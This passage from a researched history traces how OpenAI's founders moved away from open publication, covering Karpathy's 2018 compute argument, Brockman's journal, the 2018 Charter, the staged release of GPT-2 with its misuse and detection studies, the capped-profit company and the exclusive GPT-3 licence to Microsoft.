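Andrej Karpathy was the only person in these emails who argued that open research was a competitive mistake, and he no longer worked at OpenAI. He had been on the founding team, but Musk hired him away in June 2017 to run Tesla's computer vision work. Field quotes an email Musk wrote at the time: "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me."

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk charts of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Google came first with 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He then asked Karpathy what to do, and Karpathy replied shortly before midnight.

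He began with DeepMind's spending, which was around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. He guessed that by 2018 it might be spending half a billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing.

He then argued that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". In his view, progress came mostly from computers, data and infrastructure, and the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. He added that other laboratories could copy a better algorithm almost immediately once it was published, but that an algorithm without scale was "inert".

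Together these claims imply that openness helps Google more than OpenAI, because Google can use OpenAI's published methods but OpenAI can't use Google's data centres. In a toy model, the strength of an AI system is the quality of its method multiplied by the computing behind it. Both laboratories start with a method of quality 1, but OpenAI has 1 unit of computing and Google has 100. If OpenAI doubles the quality of its method and keeps it secret, OpenAI scores 2 and Google scores 100. If OpenAI publishes the method, Google's score rises to 200. Karpathy concluded that a laboratory that couldn't seriously compete but did its research in the open might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

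By this calculation, keeping the method private would still have left OpenAI 50 times weaker, which is why Karpathy didn't recommend secrecy. OpenAI needed scale, and he thought the most promising source was Tesla, whose profits from self-driving cars could pay for the research. He also considered a for-profit version of OpenAI, but feared that building a product would distract the staff and that investors might push them in the wrong direction.

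There was already some evidence for the claim about copying. In July 2017 Sutskever had told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. The algorithm was almost certainly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reliable way to train programs by trial and error, which OpenAI's researchers had described in a tutorial months before they published the paper. But Sutskever included the news in a list of the team's achievements, so he apparently saw it as a success.

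OpenAI also used ideas from Google. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a new design for neural networks, and a year later OpenAI used it to build GPT, the first in the line of language models that led to ChatGPT. A small laboratory probably gains more from this kind of exchange than a large one, as Bostrom's calculation suggested. Karpathy left out this benefit to OpenAI when he considered what it gave Google.

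His own premises also make the loss from publishing look smaller. If algorithms have barely changed since the 1990s and scale decides everything, OpenAI's papers can't have been worth very much to Google. His argument works only if new algorithms matter a good deal and are easy to copy. Some, including PPO, met both conditions, but that implies progress doesn't depend entirely on computing.

Karpathy and Alexander both had doubts about openness. Alexander feared that publishing would help whoever was most careless, while Karpathy thought it would help whoever was richest. Karpathy's view also contradicted the reasoning behind OpenAI's launch, because it implied that open research would strengthen Google, the company the founders had hoped to counterbalance.

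Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later. "Andrej is exactly right," he wrote, adding that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI quoted this in March 2024, without naming Karpathy, to show that Musk had wanted to absorb the laboratory. Musk endorsed the whole email, but his own comment was about Tesla, so it is weak evidence that he had turned against open research. Karpathy worked for Tesla and Musk controlled it, so both had an interest in the conclusion.

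### Brockman's journal on money and control

Musk and the others tried to agree on a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, but the talks collapsed in September. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also wrote of Musk, "the true answer is that we want him out".

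Other passages concern Brockman's own interests. In one, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In another he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read him that line in court on 4 May 2026, after Brockman had testified that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion. Brockman answered that it was the "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

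In January 2026, OpenAI had replied to an earlier round of quotations. It said that Musk and his staff knew Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company. By its account, Musk was asking them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. They did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the laboratory anyway. In this context, Brockman's line about not wanting to say "that we're committed" reads as reluctance to lie. The fuller extract supports OpenAI's correction.

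OpenAI is less convincing on money. Its general defence, that only a for-profit company could raise enough for the mission, explains why Brockman wanted one but not why he set himself a target of a billion dollars. In the same extract, he wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He was drafting what to tell Musk, so he may have made OpenAI's position sound better than it was, and he did expect to need about $10 billion eventually. Still, the cost of computing seems to have been more a worry about the next few years than a crisis that November.

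Better evidence comes from a letter that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return", which they expected in two or three years, decide what they did. They had been bargaining with Musk and Altman, and the admission did nothing to help their position, so it's reasonable to conclude that personal gain influenced at least two of the founders in 2017.

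But they were deciding who would own OpenAI, not what it would publish. In the passages the two sides have fought over, Brockman weighs control, money and loyalty and doesn't mention sharing research. His wish for a for-profit company may have led to secrecy later, since a company with shareholders has a reason to keep valuable discoveries to itself, but this is an inference that nobody drew in the emails of the time.

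Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she ruled in January 2026 that the case should go to trial, according to Local News Matters. The jurors deliberated for two hours, OPB reported, and found that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to decide what the journal proved.

### Winning as a safety aim

In the September letter, Brockman and Sutskever also gave Musk a reason for competing that was unrelated to profit. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They meant that whoever controlled the first AGI might be able to rule everyone else. They gave no evidence that Demis Hassabis wanted to do so, and their fear may have had more to do with Google's lead than with him.

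If they believed this, then beating DeepMind was partly a safety aim for them. They worried about misuse, since a dictator could have an AGI that worked exactly as intended. Someone with this fear might act much like someone who wanted to get rich, buying chips, hiring quickly and guarding discoveries. The two should act differently when winning would give their own side too much power.

The founders faced that choice in 2017. Field describes a draft division of shares from that year that would have given Musk 51.2% of the new company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that it made no sense to escape one possible dictator by creating another. Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment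 to stay.

They had put money at risk, which is some evidence that they were sincere. They had also raised the point before. According to Zilis's notes from late August, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of an AGI. Altman also objected to Musk's control. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported his testimony that Musk, when asked what would happen to that control when he died, had talked of passing it to his children.

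By their own account, they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they were thinking about their shares. Refusing a boss with total control also served their careers, whether or not it helped humanity. In the same letter, they asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", which suggests that even the founders couldn't always separate ambition from concern.

Musk's position is harder to judge. He had feared DeepMind since before OpenAI existed and kept returning to it in private, so the fear was surely real. But each time he proposed an organisation that he would control, first a for-profit OpenAI and then Tesla. His co-founders found that troubling, and somebody afraid of concentrated power should have too. He said that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew, but according to Altman's testimony, he wouldn't sign a contract that said so.

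The fear of dictatorship could support either openness or secrecy. In 2015 it was the founders' main argument for openness, since many people with AI could restrain a tyrant. If computing power decides who wins, as Sutskever and Karpathy came to believe, publishing no longer spreads power very much, because only a few giant companies can use what is published. The founders could then have given up on openness because they had changed their minds about a fact, while keeping the same values. This is the most charitable version of the competitive explanation, and it fits the emails fairly well, though none of the founders spelled it out.

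On the evening of 31 January 2018, about an hour before Karpathy sent his email, Brockman gave Musk a different view. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try to stay a nonprofit, work more on safety, and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". It should also "be perceived as" a public good for researchers and keep other laboratories "honest and open" by example. Brockman was trying to keep a donor, and the phrase "be perceived as" suggests that he didn't value openness only for its own sake. But he was still defending it two years after Sutskever's email, on the day Musk declared OpenAI a failure.

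### What OpenAI kept releasing

OpenAI's practice in these years doesn't look much like a retreat. These are some of its better-known releases:

| Date | Release | What OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Gym, a set of standard tasks for programs that learn by trial and error | Source code |
| December 2016 | Universe, which let AI programs operate games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse | Source code |
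| April 2017 | A language model that learned to detect the mood of product reviews without being told to | Paper, source code, trained model |
| May 2017 | Baselines, reliable versions of well-known learning algorithms | Source code |
| July 2017 | PPO | Paper, source code |
| July 2017 and February 2018 | Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for training robots | Paper, then source code and simulated robot tasks |
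| June 2018 | GPT | Paper, source code, trained model |

Twice in this list OpenAI gave away a trained model, which it hadn't promised to do in 2015.

Hindsight Experience Replay is a good test of the competitive explanation. A robot learning to push a block to a target nearly always misses at first, so it gets almost no useful feedback. The method treats the place where the block ended up as if it had been the target, so the program learns something from every failure. Sutskever told Musk on 12 June 2017 that the method was "non-obvious, simple, and effective" and could solve tasks that nobody had been able to solve. A laboratory trying to protect its lead would have kept such a method secret. OpenAI published the paper less than four weeks later, the same summer Sutskever was asking for an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

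Sutskever's 2016 plan fits this behaviour better than Karpathy's argument. Under the plan, OpenAI would share everything for the time being, and nothing in the table was close to AGI. By Karpathy's reasoning, OpenAI was so weak that every paper it published was already helping Google. But the releases don't prove that the founders were being generous. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" to better pay, so it still needed other ways to attract them, such as open publication.

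One sign of change was Brockman's statement to Musk, in the same email, that "We don't encourage paper writing." At the launch, he and Sutskever had promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish. Brockman was answering Karpathy's charts, so he may have meant only that OpenAI cared more about working demonstrations than about the number of papers. The 2015 promise had also allowed for blog posts and code, but he wouldn't have described OpenAI's approach to papers that way in 2015.

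The other sign was OpenAI's handling of its Dota program, which it showed to large audiences and described on its blog without releasing the code or the trained model. The project used more computing than anything else OpenAI was doing and mattered most for attracting money. Safety can't explain the decision, because a program that plays a video game isn't dangerous. Possible reasons include a wish to stay ahead, the team's unfinished work on the five-player game, and the fact that few outsiders had the computers to train such a program anyway.

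## The 2018 Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles in which it predicted that it would publish less of its research. Ten months later it announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version because people might misuse it. By then OpenAI's staff and board included several people whose main concern was AI safety. OpenAI was also seeking investors, and it announced a for-profit company less than a month after GPT-2.

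### The publishing clause

In the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", which at the time included publishing "most of our AI research". But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

This is close to the plan Sutskever had described to Musk in January 2016, but Sutskever had tied the change to the approach of AGI. Under the Charter, any safety or security concern could be a reason to withhold research, however far off AGI was. That is closer to the exception for dangerous technology in Brockman's answers to *Wired*. "Security" is broad enough to cover a program that helps hackers, or the theft of OpenAI's discoveries by a foreign government, which Musk and Brockman had worried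 about in 2017.

Bostrom had distinguished between several kinds of openness, and the Charter follows him on some of them:

| Subject | Bostrom's advice, 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Share for now, perhaps withhold later | The same |
| Safety research | Share | The same, with growing importance |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since publicity could intensify a race | No commitment |
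| Plans and governance | Share, and let outsiders supervise | A statement of principles, but no outside supervision |
| Benefits | Make a credible commitment to share them | A commitment, but no way to enforce it |
| Close races | Leading groups should coordinate or pool research | A promise to stop competing and help a rival, under certain conditions |

The first row can't show that Bostrom influenced the Charter, because Sutskever had reached the same position before Bostrom finished his paper. The second row is more suggestive of influence, because neither Sutskever nor Brockman had separated safety research from other research in 2016, but Bostrom and Krakovna had.

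The Charter gives outsiders no right to inspect OpenAI's plans and doesn't promise to report what OpenAI's systems can do. Bostrom thought that such a right and such a promise would help people trust a laboratory that had stopped sharing its science. The lack of a promise to report is a little surprising, because OpenAI's communications director, Jack Clark, was promoting the measurement of AI progress at the time. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), presented to a House subcommittee on 18 April, has measurement and forecasting as one of its three subjects.

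OpenAI also left out of the Charter the promise on its old mission page not to keep information private for its own benefit. The Charter gives only safety and security as reasons to publish less, but it doesn't rule out commercial reasons or specify who would decide what to withhold.

The clause on races is more demanding. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The promise addresses the part of Alexander's argument that Sutskever had ignored in 2016, and OpenAI would have to give up its lead, its independence and probably a lot of money to keep it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. It also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of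 AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turned out.

Altman emailed Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." Musk's lawyers later filed the exchange in court. The draft had the same four headings as the final text, and Altman planned to release it the following week, so it very probably contained the publishing clause. If so, it was the third time in 27 months that Musk had approved a plan to share less. But he had already left OpenAI's board, and his two-word reply doesn't show that he read the clause closely.

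### Safety advocates inside and around OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that many people inside and outside the organisation had given feedback on the Charter, but didn't name them. One contributor was Dario Amodei, who had commented on Altman's blog drafts in 2015 and by then led safety work there. According to Tech Brew, which summarised an investigation by The New Yorker, Amodei's notes show that he argued for the clause about helping a rival.

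Open Philanthropy had the most formal role of any outside group. The foundation gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed for his governance board. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years, roughly a fifth of all donations the nonprofit ever received. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another director for overseeing safety and governance.

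Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce the risks, but that laboratories might instead need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It cited OpenAI's mission page as evidence that OpenAI had since moved toward the second view, and wrote that it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

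The write-up lists *Should AI Be Open?* as one of its three sources. The foundation cited it for the founders' remarks to Levy, not for Alexander's argument, although it had similar doubts about broad distribution.

Karnofsky can't have caused the change on the mission page, because OpenAI made it before he joined the board. The foundation's money might have encouraged it. OpenAI had first approached the foundation for help with safety research, and it had a reason to reassure potential funders who worried about openness. No released email connects the money to the change, however, and according to Brockman's and Sutskever's private accounts, the founders already held the view behind it.

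Karnofsky was in a better position to influence the Charter, which OpenAI wrote while he was a director. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Publication policy wasn't on his list. He also had close personal ties to the safety staff. The foundation disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both advised the foundation. He could easily have discussed the Charter at home, and the minutes would not record those conversations.

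*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018, considered how criminals, governments and other groups might misuse AI over the next few years, for example to automate fraud or propaganda. It suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some work before publishing it, or let people use a system without giving them a copy. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of Bostrom's institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge, and its 26 authors included Clark, Amodei and Michael Page of OpenAI.

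This safety argument doesn't assume a hard takeoff or a race to AGI. Alexander feared an AI that nobody could control, but a fraudster can do harm with an AI that follows instructions. The argument can therefore justify withholding quite ordinary systems. OpenAI soon applied it to GPT-2, and Brundage, who joined the company later in 2018, helped run the release.

### A sentence missing from the tax form

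American charities must describe their mission each year to the tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's tax forms for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 form, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2018 form leaves this out.

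The omission fits the Charter, in which OpenAI also made no commitment to share its capabilities. But charities fill in the form after the year ends, so OpenAI may have cut the sentence in 2019, after withholding GPT-2 or setting up its for-profit company. It gave no reason for the change. It kept the statement that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" until it cut the whole description to one sentence on the form for 2024.

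The forms' safety language changed separately. The 2024 form omitted the word "safely", which Fortune reported had been in every earlier one. But according to Willison's comparison, OpenAI added the word only in 2022, though earlier forms mentioned "safe AI technology".

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

A language model like GPT-2 learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

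On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the full trained model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. GPT-2 made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water, but on familiar topics about half its samples were reasonable.

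OpenAI quoted the Charter's publishing clause and suggested that GPT-2 might be "the early beginnings of such concerns". It said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and it admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

GPT-2 was nowhere near AGI, so under Sutskever's 2016 plan OpenAI would have published it. The decision fits Brockman's exception for dangerous technology much better, since he had implied only a delay. OpenAI released the rest of the model over the next nine months:

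| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI later called this its "original staged release plan", but in the February announcement it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the idea of a staged release in the May update. The plan seems to have developed partly in response to events, including how quickly others were building similar models.

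From May, OpenAI also gave selected researchers access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the legal agreement. Partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish it only for safety reasons. The founders had never written such a clear limit on their own secrecy. But the agreement also banned commercial use, which protected OpenAI's business interests as well as the public.

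### Testing for misuse, credibility and detection

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that they had written code to do it, and most seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues reported that this talk came from media coverage of the February announcement and had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had apparently drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring was unlikely to detect governments or sophisticated criminals.

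Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. An early study used the best samples, chosen by a person. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

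In a second study, Kreps and McCain removed the human selection. They had each of the three larger models continue a news story about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and 200 people per model each read one of the continuations. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Readers often excused errors if the story seemed plausible, and none wrote that a machine might be the author.

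In November OpenAI gave, as one reason to release the full model, that it scored only slightly higher than the previous release. That comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm one more release would add. But a laboratory that compares each model only with the last one it released can reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps. The full model scored 0.84 points above the largest version that had been public in July, and OpenAI hadn't named a score at which it would stop releasing models.

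Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote propaganda that mostly matched the ideology of the texts they were trained on. An existing detector missed most of it, although it almost never mistook human writing for machine-generated text.

OpenAI's own detector identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which wouldn't be enough on a large website. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-generated and the detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It will correctly flag 95 machine-generated posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags will be false. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about one flag in eleven would be false. Accuracy also depended on the method used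 to select the model's words. Some detectors did no better than chance when the method differed from the one they were trained on.

Some of these results gave OpenAI reasons for caution, since people found the text credible, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors weren't reliable enough. The case for release rested mainly on the lack of observed misuse and on what other laboratories were doing. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because "motivated actors can still replicate results". OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release as a test case that other developers could learn from.

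### Too dangerous, or good publicity?

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers thought the decision to withhold the full model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The announcement was good publicity, because it is striking for a company to say it can't release its own product, and OpenAI ended the post by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI spent the next nine months negotiating research agreements and measuring the model's effects, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it only wanted attention.

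The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for "hinting about dangers without backing them up", but didn't take a side on whether it should have released the model. The criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had published samples and a list of possible abuses but very little evidence about how likely they were. The EFF was familiar with the subject, having helped produce the malicious-use report.

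Another response came from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release while admitting that the right answer was unclear. It stressed that OpenAI was worried about scale, because a larger model might do significant harm before people had time to think about it. It also noted that even OpenAI wasn't confident of this.

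OpenAI replied that researchers would eventually have to decide how to publish risky work, as biologists and security experts already did, and that it was better to practise early. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, agreed, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. If this is right, a false alarm over GPT-2 was acceptable because it helped prepare for a more dangerous model. But false alarms may also make people take the next warning less seriously.

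The absence of misuse doesn't show who was right, because OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger or the delay may have helped. Still, the three smaller models had been public for two to nine months without visible large-scale abuse, which suggests the danger was at least less immediate than OpenAI had feared.

Withholding GPT-2 also made OpenAI's results harder to check. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Without the dataset and the training code, outsiders had to rebuild both before they could test OpenAI's claims. Large companies could afford this more easily than universities. Two students at Brown University still published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to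 other researchers.

Some researchers thought openness was the better defence. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built Grover, a program that writes fake news, and found that it could recognise text from programs of its own kind with 92% accuracy. They argued that releasing powerful text generators would therefore help people detect fakes. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release had benefits but answered that it also enables misuse. They found that a detector based on a different kind of model worked better than one based on GPT-2, so defenders may not need the attacker's own program.

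OpenAI's choice of what to release is evidence about its motives. It published the method in a paper, so any well-funded competitor could rebuild the model, but it withheld the trained model from people who couldn't. A company worried mainly about Google would have done the opposite. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mostly attackers of low and middling skill, which matches the reason OpenAI gave in February. Safety is a weaker explanation for releasing only part of the dataset, since nobody needs the training data to misuse a finished model. Copyright or a wish to keep an advantage would explain that decision better than a fear of misuse.

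A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased version secret. Irene Solaiman, lead author of the GPT-2 report, gives a later example in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, first let people use it over the internet, but the model leaked 12 days later.

### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI introduced OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board would control it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

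In a draft he sent Musk five days earlier, Altman wrote that OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars" for computing and staff and hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. He told Musk that OpenAI was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. That July, Microsoft announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The for-profit plan was older than GPT-2. On 25 March 2018, about a week before Altman sent Musk the Charter, Zilis reported that Altman was designing an investment for large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their money. She thought the companies were interested mainly "for access reasons". In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources". The founders were therefore preparing to take investors' money at the same time as they were preparing to publish less, although the Charter gives only safety and security as reasons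 for publishing less.

This doesn't prove that they wanted secrecy for the investors' sake. A company that sells access to a model has a reason to keep its design private, but in 2019 OpenAI had no such product, and Altman's draft ruled out focusing on commercial products for the time being. OpenAI released the whole GPT-2 model eight months after creating the company. Investors also had to agree that the Charter came before their profits, so they could not easily object if OpenAI withheld research for safety or gave safety research away. But they could benefit if OpenAI found safety reasons to withhold something valuable, and no outsider had the power to check those reasons.

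Karnofsky had already opposed a for-profit OpenAI in the autumn of 2017, when Zilis noted that the plan had "irked" him and that he might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't committed to anything. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*) that Karnofsky also objected to the capped-profit structure because it undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes list him as abstaining. OpenAI told the reporters that several employees remembered an abstention. Either way, the foundation's board seat didn't give it a veto.

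### Accounts from inside the company

Amodei tried to protect the Charter during the negotiations with Microsoft. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the promise to help a rival, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei eventually made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman said he didn't remember this. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has an interest in how people see the dispute. If his account is accurate, OpenAI gave up the Charter's most demanding safety promise for money about fourteen months after making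 it.

Safety-minded employees had some power because OpenAI needed them. According to the same article, OpenAI's executives considered getting rival governments to compete to fund the company in its early years, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, an adviser on policy and ethics, thought the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war. Openness had helped OpenAI recruit in 2015, but by 2019 some of its most valuable researchers cared more about caution, so a careful release could also help it keep people. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI sought applicants who were excited about language models and about "thinking through their policy implications".

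The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and published her findings in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. As The Next Web (2020) reported, she found that OpenAI's private conduct didn't match its public claims. She thought that competition and the need for money had eroded its commitment to openness. In her 2025 book on the company, she also described beliefs about AI safety as a major influence on its history, including on the split that led Amodei to leave.

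Hao's 2020 article contains the clearest example of secrecy for competitive reasons. OpenAI had studied how much AI systems improve with more data and computing power. According to Hao, it hid the results for about six months because it considered them its main competitive advantage, and it told employees and interns not to reveal them. Bostrom had warned that news of rapid progress could make rivals race harder, which is a possible safety argument for the secrecy, but Hao didn't report that OpenAI gave that reason. Another laboratory could have learned from the results that it was worth spending far more on larger models, though they couldn't help anyone write spam or fake news. OpenAI published them in January 2020, two months after it released the last version of GPT-2.

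## What the founders said later, in public and in court, 2020 to 2026

From 2020 OpenAI had a product to sell, and its leaders began to give commercial reasons for withholding research. Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI was withholding research because of competition for the time being, and that safety would become the reason later. Much of what the founders have said since then comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which they all had money or a reputation to protect. The lawsuit ended in May 2026 without a decision on why OpenAI became less open.

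### Licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper explained how the model worked and what text it was trained on, but this time OpenAI didn't release the trained model. Instead, from June, it sold access through an API, which lets outside programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anybody who misused it.

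The last reason is a strong safety argument, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September. Microsoft got a copy of the model, and everyone else had to use the API. The licence would have been worth very little if anybody could download GPT-3, so OpenAI now had a partner that benefited from its secrecy. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, excerpted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, the 2019 agreement had given Microsoft a licence to a single model. Microsoft's interest in secrecy grew in March 2021, when it secured commercial rights to every model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI.

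Musk wrote on Twitter that the GPT-3 deal seemed "like the opposite of open". In October, according to Field's summary of their exchange, Altman texted Musk that he saw no way to "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that he thought Microsoft was the best way to get them "with the least compromise". He added that OpenAI could still release its own work and would keep offering API access "to everyone". Musk had also used the expression "hold a candle to" in 2018, about Google, when he wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

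Altman didn't mention misuse, though OpenAI had publicly given it as a reason four months earlier. Musk's complaint was partly about Microsoft, so it was natural for Altman to answer by talking about money. But Musk had also complained about openness, and Altman could easily have cited safety, since Musk had approved a draft of the Charter. Altman instead offered access to a product, which is closer to benefit-sharing than to openness. Musk replied that OpenAI shouldn't "appear to be" hypocritical and should at least change its name.

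### Open source as a way to hurt rivals

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders discussed releasing more, largely to hold back competitors rather than for reasons of principle or safety. That August the British company Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through the lawsuit. Altman wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to release it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

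The remark about funding was consistent with other messages from the same month, which Heath also quotes. In them, OpenAI's leaders discussed Inflection, a rival laboratory co-founded by their own investor Reid Hoffman. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors.

Altman didn't argue in the quoted passage that keeping new competitors from raising money might make the race safer, though that argument can be made. In the race model that Bostrom helped to build, more teams usually mean more risk. The board Altman was writing to included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who wanted an AI safety expert on the board and helped to remove him a year later. If he had a safety benefit in mind, he had good reason to mention it to them.

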